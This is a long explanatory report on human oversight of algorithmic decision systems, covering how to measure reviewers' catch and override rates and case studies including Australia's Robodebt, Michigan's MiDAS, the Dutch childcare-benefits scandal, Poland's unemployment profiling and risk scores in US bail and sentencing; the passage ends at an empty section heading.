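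He examines three requirements for meaningful oversight. The first is that reviewers are free to override the system. In most high-stakes settings they already are, but they tend to use that freedom badly. The second is that they understand the system, but explanations have not reliably helped them spot its mistakes. The third is that they weigh all the relevant information, but people tend to defer to automated advice and focus on whatever the algorithm emphasises. The job itself may also be badly conceived. An office buys a model because it predicts better than its staff, then asks the same staff to judge its predictions, which is harder than making their own.

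Green's second objection is that the promise of human review makes the public and the legislature worry less about a doubtful algorithm, and moves responsibility from the managers and the vendor to the front-line official. The company that supplies the benefits office can advertise its model as more accurate than any caseworker, then respond to a scandal by blaming the caseworker who missed the error. He thinks that managers who distrust a model enough to count on frequent overrides should improve it or stop using it. The worked example supports this, because cutting the error rate from 20% to 4% prevented far more errors than the caseworkers did.

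Green would replace this reliance on individual reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight, which has two stages. The agency first writes a report justifying its use of the algorithm. Green would ban some uses however accurate the algorithm is. For the rest, the agency has to consider how much individual judgment the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm could take the leading role in decisions that need little discretion. People should decide without the algorithm if it is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion. In mixed cases, people should decide by default and use the algorithm's help only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

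If the plan combines people with an algorithm, the agency must also test the combination. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on laypeople, which are quick and can expose basic problems, and then testing the officials who would use the system. The agency would have to show that people can perform the oversight it assigns to them, and monitor overrides once the system is running.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report, and the agency may not use the algorithm until it has approval. Green's model for cities is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires municipal departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. The benefits office's report would have to separate two questions that the score combines: whether income exceeded the limit, which is largely a matter of fact, and whether to stop payments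 to a family in difficulty, which may call for judgment if the law gives the office a choice.

The evidence is arguably less uniform than Green's conclusion suggests. He mentions an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. The bird experiment and the pooled gain in tasks where people alone outperform the AI are also favourable to human review. These results are compatible with his proposal, because he asks agencies to find out in advance whether theirs is one of the favourable cases.

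Gaube and colleagues reply that oversight can work if organisations design it deliberately. They judge it by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and describe at least three layers. In the first, someone corrects individual outputs in real time. In the second, developers and others monitor aggregate results and retrain or redesign the system. In the third, compliance staff enforce legal and contractual duties. Their disagreement with Green is partly over terminology, since he uses "human oversight" only for judgment at the moment of an individual prediction. The two sides agree on much, including that some oversight may be beyond human ability and that poorly arranged oversight gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. The framework is useful for assigning tasks, but it includes no catch rates to show that the first layer works.

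The EDPS describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux to build distrust of the reviewers into the institution. Organisations would justify their systems, rotate the people who supervise them, involve several people in decisions and publish the results of tests of human oversight. Anyone harmed could go to court. The proposal resembles Green's first stage but puts more weight on limiting the overseers' power.

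*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) seeks to take Green's criticism further. It advises readers who see the phrase "human in the loop" to ask what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it. This is a sensible test, but the paper's inference from the pooled experiments that better models may lead to worse outcomes is less convincing. When the AI was better than people, the combination did worse than the AI alone, but it also showed its largest improvement over people alone (g = 0.74). A better model can therefore improve decisions even if reviewers undo part of the gain.

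Green's strongest proposal is to put the burden of proof on the agency. Public approval is less certain to protect claimants, since an elected council might approve a model that treats an unpopular group harshly. Approval in advance is also little evidence of how caseworkers will behave two years later, so the office needs ways to measure whether its reviewers catch errors.

### Measuring the review

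If the office logs both the recommendation and the decision, the override rate is the easiest figure to obtain, but it is also easy to misread. The EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. Like the benefits office's 9,900 confirmations, that figure alone does not show how good the officers' judgment was.

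Without review, there would be 400 errors in the benefits office. The caseworkers who increased that number had an override rate of 3.12%, but other teams could have the same rate and leave very different numbers of errors.

| Team, each changing 312 of 10,000 recommendations | Wrongful suspensions prevented | Justified suspensions cancelled | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 78% of errors and adds none | 312 | 0 | 88 |
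| Catches 30% of errors and wrongly overrides 2% of correct recommendations | 120 | 192 | 472 |
| Overrides files at random | 12 | 300 | 688 |

A manager who sets a minimum override rate could make decisions worse, because the quickest way to meet the target is to override at random. The rate is more useful as a warning sign when tracked over time. If it falls from 3% to 0.5% in the month after a software update, either the model has improved or the caseworkers have stopped checking, and the office should find out which.

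Time per case can show that a reviewer did not check a decision. If reading the payslips and comparing the two income records takes at least five minutes, a caseworker who confirms a suspension in forty seconds cannot have done both. A long time is much weaker evidence that the caseworker did the check, because he may have left the file open while doing something else.

A blind second review can estimate all three rates. A second caseworker decides a random sample of files afresh, without seeing the score or the first decision, and the office compares the two decisions with the model's recommendation. Errors are rare, so the estimate of the catch rate is imprecise. In a sample of 500 files, about 20 recommendations would be wrong. If the first caseworkers had corrected six of them, the 95% interval for the catch rate would run from about 15% to 52%. The second caseworker also makes mistakes.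 If he too rejects 2% of correct recommendations, he will report about ten errors that do not exist, so someone more senior has to settle the disagreements, contacting the claimant if necessary.

The sample should also include some claims that scored below 50. The EDPS recommends samples that represent different groups, with closer scrutiny where risk is high or the system's confidence is low. If the office samples some kinds of file more heavily, it must correct for this when it calculates the overall rates.

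Seeded cases make up for the rarity of real errors by adding errors on purpose. In airport security, Threat Image Projection software inserts pictures of fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and gives the screener immediate feedback. The benefits office could create files for fictitious claimants whose payslips show that the recommended suspension is wrong, and mix 60 of them into a year's work, roughly one every four working days. A blind review would need about 1,500 real files to find as many errors.

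If caseworkers catch 18 of the 60, the estimated catch rate is 30%, with a 95% interval of about 20% to 43%. If 4% of recommendations are wrong and caseworkers wrongly override 2% of the correct ones, they must catch 48% of the wrong ones to remove as many errors as they add. The whole interval is below 48%, so even this small test would be enough to conclude that review was adding more errors than it removed. To narrow the interval to about five points either side, the office would need about 320 seeded cases.

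The conclusion depends on an accurate estimate of the false-override rate, f, which seeded errors do not measure. Suppose a blind review finds that caseworkers changed 10 of 500 correct recommendations, a rate of 2% with an interval from about 1.1% to 3.6%. At 1.1%, the break-even catch rate drops to 26%, and the office could no longer be confident that its review did harm. Because correct recommendations are so numerous, a small uncertainty about f matters more than a large one about the catch rate, h, so an office that tests only whether its staff catch errors omits the more important measurement.

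Seeded cases test only for errors that somebody thought of, so the office should copy those errors from mistakes that claimants have exposed on appeal. If the seeded errors are more obvious than real ones, the catch rate will overstate how often reviewers catch real errors. The software must also stop each seeded case before it results in a letter or a payment.

To detect selective adherence, the office needs a separate catch rate for each group. Suppose that 300 of the 400 wrong recommendations concern majority claimants and 100 concern a minority. If caseworkers catch 35% of the errors in the first group and 15% in the second, they correct 105 and 15, and the overall catch rate is still 30%. The office could test for this difference with pairs of seeded files that differ only in the claimant's name, but it would need many pairs, because catching 12 of 30 errors in one group and 6 of 30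 in the other could still be due to chance.

### Remedies for over-reliance

Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the algorithm's output has some of the best direct evidence behind it. Green, who is sceptical of most remedies, cites experiments in which people used an algorithm's suggestions better after committing to a preliminary answer. The EDPS recommends the approach for non-urgent work and notes that some radiologists already work this way. It also lets the office count how often caseworkers change their minds after seeing the score.

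The drawback is that the caseworker has to do the whole job every time, so the model no longer saves time on the claims it flags. At the benefits office, he would also know the recommendation before opening a file, because only claims that score 50 or more enter the queue. Adding some low-scoring claims to the queue would keep him from knowing the recommendation in advance, but it would also create more work.

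The evidence for limiting reviewers' workload is less direct. According to the EDPS, research on aviation and other fields found that time pressure makes automation bias worse, but a benefits office cannot work out from this how many minutes a file needs. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) gives an impression of what it is like to review in haste. In four workshops, specialists in psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check the grades an AI system had given to 82 test answers, about 15 seconds each.

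Many participants in the study by Faas and colleagues tried to check everything, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses, concentrate on borderline cases, or pick answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade. The first two strategies make sense for a benefits office, but the third would leave the most complicated claims unexamined, and those are plausibly the ones the model gets wrong. The study examined how people experienced the task and did not measure how many errors they caught, so it supports better job design but does not show that better design helps reviewers catch more errors.

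Staff who disagree with the system need protection from the consequences. The EDPS considers that operators can intervene only if they do not fear repercussions, and reports that some local managers in Poland's employment service discouraged or prohibited overrides. In the 2025 experiment with 1,400 professionals, people adjusted their decisions to what they took to be their employer's interests, which suggests why protection matters. None of this evidence tests protection itself. A fairly simple test would be for the office to guarantee in half of its teams that an honest override will never count against anyone, and then compare the two groups' results on seeded cases.

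Some agencies require a written reason and a supervisor's approval for every override. Green lists this among the practices that still need evaluation. It should reduce false overrides, but it also makes agreeing with the model easier than overriding it. If the rule halved the benefits office's false overrides to 1% and lowered its catch rate from 30% to 25%, total errors would fall from 472 to 396, but 20 more people would lose payments they were entitled to. Requiring a reason for confirmations as well would remove the incentive to agree, though it would take longer.

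Adding a second reviewer is another common proposal, and its effect depends on the rule for disagreements. Suppose 400 of 10,000 recommended suspensions are wrong, and two caseworkers working independently each catch 30% of the errors and wrongly override 2% of the correct recommendations. If either of them can cancel a suspension, together they catch 51% of the errors, but false overrides rise to almost 4% and total errors reach 576. If both must agree to cancel, total errors fall to 368, but they prevent only 36 wrongful suspensions, compared with 120 for a single reviewer. An office mainly concerned about claimants would choose the first rule, and one that counts all errors equally would choose the second. Real pairs will differ less from a single reviewer, because two caseworkers will often miss the same errors. The EDPS notes that the second person's judgment is less biased if neither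 knows what the other decided.

Letting operators experience the system's failures during training can reduce automation bias, according to research the EDPS cites, but Green's sources indicate that no training eliminates it. Seeded cases with immediate feedback continue to expose reviewers to failures in their daily work, so they can reduce the bias as well as measure how well reviewers catch errors.

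The office could also change what the model does. In nearly all the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, the AI proposed a complete answer and a person made the final choice. Only three assigned the person and the AI fixed, separate parts of the task. Their average result was positive (g = 0.22) but far too uncertain to rely on. The benefits office might, for example, have the software report the gap between the two April income figures and leave the caseworker to explain it, with no score or recommendation to confirm.

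## Welfare, tax and immigration decisions

A caseworker in the invented benefits office has to find out why two income figures differ. Australia's government automated that step, and its system charged welfare recipients for debts they did not owe. Human checkpoints in real agencies have failed in four main ways: the agency removed the checkpoint, the reviewer lacked the information to judge the output, disagreeing took more effort than agreeing, or the reviewer lacked the time or authority to disagree. Most of the five cases below fit more than one. Several also involved laws or policies that would have harmed people even if someone had carefully checked each file.

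### Australia: debts without a caseworker

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, sought to recover supposed welfare overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The Department of Human Services took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the result with the income that person had reported each fortnight. If the figures differed, the system automatically raised a debt, according to *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*, an article in the Australian Computer Society's magazine, *Information Age*.

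Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, lost her job, and then claimed benefits for 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging her yearly income of A$26,000 gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those in which she earned nothing, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000. If each dollar of income reduced her benefit by 50 cents, the system would demand A$6,500 that she did not owe. Averaging does little harm to someone with a steady wage, so the errors affected people with irregular work, who are also more likely to need benefits for part of a year.

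Before Robodebt, compliance officers could ask employers for payroll records when the figures didn't match. Robodebt removed this check and required recipients to explain the gap themselves, sometimes with payslips from jobs they had left years earlier. If they did not, the system used their average income. It then sent a letter demanding payment, which no official had authorised, according to the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *AI & Algorithmic Risks Report Netherlands* (2024), which discusses the scheme as a warning for other countries. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reported that the inquiry into Robodebt described the automation as a set of business rules that could not depart from defined actions.

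The government argued in its defence that averaging was an established method and that recipients could correct the figures. Officials had averaged incomes before 2015, but on a smaller scale and usually with a person examining the case. The chance to correct the figures was also of little use to someone whose former employer had closed. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, the public inquiry that Catherine Holmes led from August 2022, concluded that averaging, as the department used it, was inaccurate and unlawful.

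In November 2014, before the scheme started, lawyers inside government advised the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, that the proposed averaging "did not accord with legislation". The inquiry found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to the Department of Human Services at the time, according to *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*, an article in the lawyers' journal LSJ. In January 2015 the human services minister received a brief that identified a possible need to change the law, but the government went ahead without changing it.

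The scheme had attracted heavy criticism by the end of 2016 but continued until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary of the inquiry's report written by APRA, Australia's financial supervisor. During those years an administrative tribunal repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging, and several oversight bodies held inquiries, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. But a tribunal decision in favour of one recipient did not oblige the department to stop sending letters to others. The turning point was a Federal Court case brought by a recipient, Deanna Amato, in which the government conceded in November 2019 that averaging had not been a lawful basis for her debt. The government abandoned the scheme in May 2020.

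According to Information Age, 526,000 people received debt notices. Some took out loans, used credit cards or emptied their retirement savings to pay. The inquiry also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. It called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", a finding the prime minister quoted on the day of publication (Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*). In a 2021 class-action settlement, the government agreed to pay A$112 million on top of refunding and cancelling debts. After the inquiry revealed how much officials had known, the claimants reopened the case, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to the court's approval.

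### Michigan: fraud findings by default

Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake two years before Robodebt. In October 2013 it switched on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which compared claims with the wages that employers reported each quarter. The software could spread those wages evenly over the weeks of the quarter, so someone who had worked for the first month and claimed benefits for the other two could look as if she had been working throughout.

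In Michigan, an overpayment could lead to a finding of fraud, which requires intent, as well as a debt like those in Australia. MiDAS sent claimants a multiple-choice questionnaire that included a question about whether they had intentionally given false information. The agency often sent it to online accounts that claimants had stopped checking when their benefits ended. If they did not reply within ten days, the system recorded fraud. The agency then demanded the benefits back with a penalty of four times the amount, and could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

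An official should have decided whether the evidence showed intent, but no official did so for about 40,000 fraud findings made between October 2013 and August 2015. The agency later reviewed these findings and concluded that 85% were wrong. It also reviewed about 22,600 findings in which staff had some involvement, and 44% of those were wrong. In total, roughly 44,000 findings of fraud were false.

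The second figure is useful because Robodebt has no comparable figure. If the two groups of cases were alike, human involvement roughly halved the error rate, but they may have differed, since staff could have received the cases in which claimants had replied. Even if human involvement did halve the error rate, nearly half of the fraud findings involving a person were false. This suggests that the problem with MiDAS was missing information as well as the removal of a human check. An employee who saw spread-out wages and an unanswered questionnaire had no evidence of what the claimant intended.

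Many people discovered the accusation only when the state took their money. Legal clinics and trade unions noticed the pattern, and a federal lawsuit in 2015 put pressure on the agency, which stopped making fully automatic findings that year. In court the state argued that claimants had sued too late and that they could not claim damages from the state for a breach of the Michigan constitution. Michigan's Supreme Court rejected the first argument in 2019 and the second in 2022. Neither argument defended the fraud findings, which would be hard to defend given the agency's own review. By 2022 the state had refunded about $21 million, and that October it settled the constitutional case for a further $20 million.

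### The Netherlands: a high score without a reason

The Dutch tax authority, which also pays childcare benefit, began using a model in 2013 to score benefit applications by their risk of being wrong. Officials manually examined those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the officials received no information about why an application had scored highly, so they had to look for a problem without knowing what it might be or whether there was one.

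One of the factors in the model was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. A reviewer who couldn't see the factors could not notice or discount this one. The authority argued that it needed nationality to check whether applicants were entitled to benefits. The Dutch data-protection regulator concluded in 2020 that the model did not need the data for that purpose and that its use was discriminatory. It fined the authority €2.75 million in 2021. These reviews would not have counted as meaningful under the regulator's later view, described earlier, that an official must understand the selection rule.

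But the model accounts for only part of the scandal. In the best-known group of cases, staff on a fraud team suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven and decided to stop the benefits of hundreds of its customers before establishing what any of them had done. Officials then demanded extensive paperwork, and often rejected parents' evidence without saying what was missing from it.

The heaviest losses came from the way the authority applied the law. Parents had to pay part of the childcare costs. If a parent who had received €10,000 in a year could not prove that she had paid the last €500 of her share, the authority reclaimed the full €10,000. An official who reviewed her file without error would still have billed her for the full amount. The case is therefore also an example of lack of authority, because officials did not consider themselves free to reclaim a smaller sum.

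Ministers and the tax authority maintained that the law required this. The record gives them some support, since the country's highest administrative court, the Council of State, had upheld the practice for years. In October 2019, however, the same court decided that the authority could take proportionality into account, under a statute that had not changed in the relevant respect. There had also been internal advice to change course. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, wrote in a memo that it had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven cases and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow the advice. (In December 2024 she became the state secretary responsible for compensating them.)

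The parents' lawyer, the national ombudsman, journalists and a few members of parliament brought the affair to light between 2017 and 2019. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* (Unprecedented Injustice), in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. Families had gone into debt, and some had lost their homes. Each parent the state recognises as a victim receives at least €30,000, and many receive more after an individual assessment. The state was still working through these assessments in 2025, more than five years after the court changed its position.

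### The United Kingdom: disagreement takes longer

The Home Office's tool for identifying and prioritising immigration cases, known as IPIC, searches the department's records using rules that staff wrote. It lists, in order of priority, people for whom staff might take a particular immigration action next. Managers can narrow the list. A member of staff then accepts a recommendation if the action is appropriate and rejects it if not.

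Staff have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, according to *Automating the hostile environment*, an analysis by the campaign group Privacy International of internal documents it obtained. Staff also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. This second difference has attracted less attention but may be worse, because officials have more time to reconsider leaving someone alone than to reconsider an enforcement action.

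Suppose a caseworker reviews 100 recommendations and believes that 20 are inappropriate. If she must spend three minutes explaining each disagreement, rejecting all 20 takes an hour longer than accepting them. She could reject the ten clearest cases and accept the rest. The explanations are still useful because the people who maintain the rules can use them to find which rules are producing poor recommendations. Asking for a short reason for acceptances too, the remedy suggested earlier for the benefits office, would preserve that use.

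In a freedom-of-information dispute, the Home Office told the ICO, the British data-protection regulator, that IPIC only makes recommendations, that there are no targets for accepting or rejecting them, and that it encourages staff to reject any that are inappropriate. It added that accepting a recommendation does not carry out the action, which staff must still enter in the main casework system. The ICO accepted these explanations in its *Decision notice* (2024), having read the unredacted user guides and found that they supported the Home Office's account.

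The notice gives the Home Office only limited support, because the regulator was deciding whether the department could withhold parts of its documents and did not test how staff used the tool. Privacy International's concern about backlogs and casework targets could also hold without a target for acceptances, since a target for completed cases would still favour accepting. The second step, entering an accepted action in another system, is a further check only if the person reconsiders the case while doing so, because typing in data does not count under the regulator's draft criteria.

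The Home Office samples data from its rules once a year to check that they work. From the department's description, this check would not reveal how many poor recommendations staff accept. Privacy International's analysis gives no acceptance rate either, and it does not identify anyone whom staff wrongly detained or removed after following the tool. The documents therefore show that the design favours agreement, but not how many decisions it has changed. The possible harm is serious. According to Privacy International, training materials mention deportations and the conditions of immigration bail, and the department's records have contained a wrong name, photograph or immigration status in thousands of cases. A caseworker who relies on a faulty record lacks both the information and the incentive to disagree with the tool.

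The Home Office and the campaigners also disagree about what IPIC does. The department says that IPIC only suggests which case a caseworker should take up next, and does not recommend whether to grant an application or bail. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a system that selects people for possible removal can determine whose file an enforcement officer opens next without ordering the removal. Whether this significantly affects the person depends on what the officer then does, including whether the officer looks at the case afresh.

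The details took about a year of information requests to obtain. In the dispute that led to the regulator's notice, the first request was made in October 2023. The Home Office released redacted user guides on 1 October 2024, after the regulator formally ordered it to respond. The Home Office argued that migrants could use fuller details to make their cases a low priority. On 18 August 2025, Privacy International (2025) complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool, used to review electronic monitoring, arguing that migrants appear to be subject to automated decisions without adequate human review. Computer Weekly reported that the ICO could prohibit the Home Office from using the tools in this way. It is unclear whether the ICO has reached a decision.

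### Poland: a power that clerks rarely used

In 2014 Poland required its labour offices to sort unemployed people into three profiles. A clerk asked each person 24 questions and entered the answers into software, which calculated how far the person was from the labour market and how ready they were to work. The profile determined what help the office could offer. People in the third profile, about a third of the total, could get very little help and were usually excluded from the training, internships and subsidies open to people in the second.

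The clerk was supposed to consider whether the profile fitted the person, and could change it. According to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, clerks changed it in 0.58% of cases. The foundation attributed this to a lack of time, fear of supervisors' reactions and a belief, close to automation bias, that the software was objective. As noted earlier, the European Data Protection Supervisor found that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes, even though clerks had the legal authority to make them.

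An override rate as low as 0.58% does not by itself prove that review had failed, and in Poland there was no obvious way to find out. The profile was a category invented to allocate help, so nobody could check it against a correct answer, as they could check whether a benefit payment was due. The labour ministry could have compared similar people who received different profiles to see whether the assignments helped them find work. Without such a comparison, a clerk who disagreed with the calculated profile had only her impression of the person as grounds for changing it.

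The rate also understates disagreement. *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) describes clerks and unemployed people who adapted their answers to obtain the profile they wanted. A clerk who expects a formal change to cause trouble can choose a more favourable answer during the interview, and she will be recorded as agreeing with the result. Adapting answers may have helped some people, but it also made a person's chances depend on which clerk she met, and it corrupted the data the ministry would have needed to improve the tool.

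The ministry defended the system by arguing that profiling would match help to individual needs and that a clerk made the final decision. The first claim fits poorly with a design that put millions of people into three groups, and the override rate and the clerks' reasons undermine the second. Poland's Supreme Audit Office criticised the system in 2018. In June of that year, the Constitutional Tribunal ruled on a complaint by the country's human rights commissioner. It held that parliament should have set out in a statute which data the offices could collect, instead of leaving this to a ministerial regulation. Parliament abolished the profiles in 2019. The people whom the third profile excluded had lost opportunities, not money they already held, so the state had no obvious sum to refund.

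### Harm that a better review would have left in place

One way to separate failures of review from failures of law or policy is to imagine that every agency had an ideal reviewer, with the right evidence and enough time but no power to change the rules.

| Case | What the ideal reviewer would have corrected | What she could not have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Debts that payslips showed to be wrong | An instruction to treat average income as proof |
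| MiDAS | Fraud findings without evidence of intent | A penalty of four times the overpayment for real fraud |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Unfounded suspicion of individual parents | Repayment of a full year's benefit because of a small shortfall |
| Polish profiling | A profile that did not fit the person | The limits on help for everyone in the third profile |
| Home Office tool | Recommendations based on a wrong name or an outdated status | The enforcement policy that the rules carry out |

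A human reviewer would have made the greatest difference in Michigan, where most of the harm came from accusations that the evidence did not support. In the Netherlands, a reviewer would have spared the parents whom officials wrongly suspected, but parents who really had a shortfall would still have lost just as much.

Robodebt is harder to classify. A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* summarised the inquiry's main message as "There should have been a human in the loop". That is right if the human could obtain payslips and had to base the debt on them. If the department had only added officials to approve each letter, and told them that income averaging was valid, they would have signed hundreds of thousands of unlawful demands. They would have had no reason to know about the legal advice of November 2014, which had not reached their department.

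Beyond adding a person, the inquiry recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services, a clear way for affected people to seek a review, and publication of business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. Publishing the rules would have been especially useful in this case, because a welfare lawyer who read that the system divided yearly income by 26 could have identified the error in 2015 without seeing any claimant's file.

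## Police and court decisions

A judge deciding whether to release someone before trial has to predict whether he will come to court and stay out of trouble. No document can settle that question in the way a payslip can show that a benefits office was wrong to stop a payment. If she releases him and he commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but if she keeps him in jail, nobody learns what he would have done. Many courts and police forces give their staff a risk score to help with such predictions, and leave them at least partly free to disagree with it.

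### A few minutes on the telephone

Kentucky's bail judges were told each defendant's risk level by telephone. From March 2011 to mid-2013, court employees known as pretrial officers answered 12 yes-or-no questions about each arrested person and added up the points, as McKay explains in *Who decides?* (2025). A pending case added 7 points, a history of drug or alcohol abuse added 2, and having no verified means of support added 1. A total of up to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate risk, and 14 to 24 high risk.

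The officer called a judge within 24 hours of the person's arrival at the jail and described the defendant and the alleged offence. The judge decided in a few minutes, according to Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025). She heard the defendant's risk level but not the number of points. She would hear the same level for a defendant with 6 points as for one with 13, but a different level for one with 14, who might differ from the defendant with 13 only in having no proof of income.

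### Loomis and the written warnings

Sentencing judges usually see a risk score in writing. In Wisconsin, a corrections officer prepares a report on the offender, which may include an assessment by COMPAS, a commercial tool. COMPAS uses the person's criminal file and an interview to rate three kinds of risk from 1 to 10. Its developer, Northpointe, treated the formula as a trade secret.

In 2013 prosecutors charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three scales. The trial judge mentioned these ratings, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

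Loomis argued on appeal that he could not check a secret formula, and that a score based on group statistics had deprived him of an individual sentence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected both arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). It noted that he could check the 21 answers about his record that came with the score, including a count of 12 previous arrests, and could argue that other facts made the score misleading. This protects a defendant against a mistake in his file but does not help him show that the formula gives too much weight to arrests.

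The court did restrict how judges may use the scores. They may not use one to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether the offender can safely remain in the community. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any report that contains a COMPAS score must warn the judge that:

- the developer has not disclosed how the tool weighs factors or calculates scores;
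- the scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised questions about whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk;
- the tool compares defendants with a national sample, nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring;
- the developer designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

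A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *State v. Loomis* (2017), gives three reasons to doubt that these warnings will change what judges do. First, the warnings do not tell a judge how far to discount a score. The one about minorities mentions only "questions", although journalists at ProPublica had reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at nearly twice the rate of white defendants, an analysis that Northpointe disputed. Second, judges lack the knowledge to make the adjustment. Justice Abrahamson, a member of the Wisconsin court, wrote that the court had struggled to understand COMPAS even after lengthy argument. Third, professional bodies encourage judges to use such tools, and people tend to anchor on a number, so it influences their later judgments even when it is weak evidence.

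The comment bases this prediction on general research on judgment and does not compare sentences before and after the warnings. But the duty to give other reasons also looks like a weak safeguard. The trial judge in Loomis's case said afterwards that without COMPAS the sentence "would have been exactly the same", and the higher court accepted this. He may have been right, since Loomis's lawyer said he would not have challenged the same sentence if the judge had never mentioned the score. But a judge can't easily tell how a score he has already seen affected him. If the trial judge had written down a provisional sentence before opening the COMPAS pages, as some radiologists do with their own readings, the higher court could have compared it with the final sentence.

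The permitted and forbidden uses are also hard to separate. A judge who concludes, partly from the score, that an offender cannot safely stay in the community will normally send him to prison.

### Kentucky's judges after 2011

Wisconsin's corrections department predicted that its staff would disagree with a tool such as COMPAS in about 10% of cases. Judges in Kentucky disagreed with risk-based recommendations far more often. Under a new state law in June 2011, the recommended decision for defendants with low or moderate risk was release without money bail. Judges could override the recommendation by giving the pretrial officer a reason, and a few words such as "flight risk" were enough.

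The law called for a large change in judges' decisions. About 90% of defendants scored low or moderate, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32% of cases. Albright calculates that matching this existing practice would have meant recommending release only for scores below 4, whereas the legislature recommended it for scores below 14. The legislature changed what judges were advised to do at a given level of risk, but not how that risk was calculated.

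Albright separated the effect of a recommendation from that of a prediction by comparing how decisions changed for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants with how they changed for high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing. Across about 131,000 cases, release without money rose by about 50% for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. A second comparison, limited to defendants just either side of the 14-point line, gave a rise of about 40%. Part of the rise may have come from the law's requirement that judges consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimates that judges had already used it in about 80% of cases, and attributes a rise of 30 to 40% near the line to the recommendation alone.

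A rise of 50% from 32% gives about 48%. By this rough calculation, judges still demanded money from about half of the defendants for whom the law recommended against it. The release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants also rose only slightly, from 63% to 67%, according to the American Constitution Society (2018), a lawyers' organisation. Full compliance would have raised it by 37 points. Many of the defendants whom judges now released without bail would probably have found the money anyway, so the change made them better off without adding to the number released.

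Megan Stevenson, who studied the same law before Albright, found that even these changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. More defendants missed court dates, with no offsetting fall in new arrests. She found little effect on racial disparities after accounting for differences between regions.

### Who takes the blame

Why did the recommendation change anything, if many judges already knew the risk level? Albright's explanation is that it changed the cost of a mistake. In a simplified version of the model, a judge compares two expected costs:

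- release without money costs her the chance of misconduct multiplied by the blame she would face for it;
- money bail costs her the chance that the defendant can't pay and stays in jail, multiplied by the cost she attaches to jailing him.

Suppose a defendant has a 10% chance of misconduct if released, and the judge counts the blame she would receive as a loss of 20 points. If she sets bail, he has a 40% chance of being detained, which she counts as a loss of 4 points. Her expected loss is 2 points for release and 1.6 for bail, so she sets bail. If the legislature's recommendation reduces the blame to 14 points, the expected loss for release falls to 1.4 and she releases him, even though his risk of misconduct hasn't changed.

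The data fit this explanation but don't prove it, because some judges may simply have thought they ought to follow the legislature. The explanation would also apply in reverse, since a recommendation to detain someone makes it riskier for an official to release him. Albright mentions a Milwaukee prosecutor who faced calls for his removal after a low bail that was inconsistent with the defendant's risk assessment. A benefits caseworker who overrides a recommended suspension faces a similar risk, even if nobody has told him to follow the model.

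### A randomised trial in Dane County

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, offers a cleaner test of what a score adds. The score, called the Public Safety Assessment, totals points for nine risk factors. Kosuke Imai and colleagues arranged for the judge to receive its report in a random half of cases and decide the rest without it. They analysed 1,891 first arrests.

The judge's choice between cash bail and release on a signature differed from the tool's recommendation in about 30% of cases without the report and about 25% of cases with it. In both groups, roughly two-thirds of the disagreements were cases in which the tool recommended cash bail and the judge did not impose it.

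The researchers found that the report had little overall effect on the judge's decisions, or on whether defendants later missed court or were arrested again. It may have made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men whom the tool rated as risky, but the evidence was only suggestive. In a later analysis of the same cases, the team concluded that the report did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate. Following the tool automatically would have made them less accurate, largely because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who went on to cause no trouble. The judge's freedom to disagree with the tool was worth keeping in this court, but results from one county may not apply elsewhere.

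### When judges override badly

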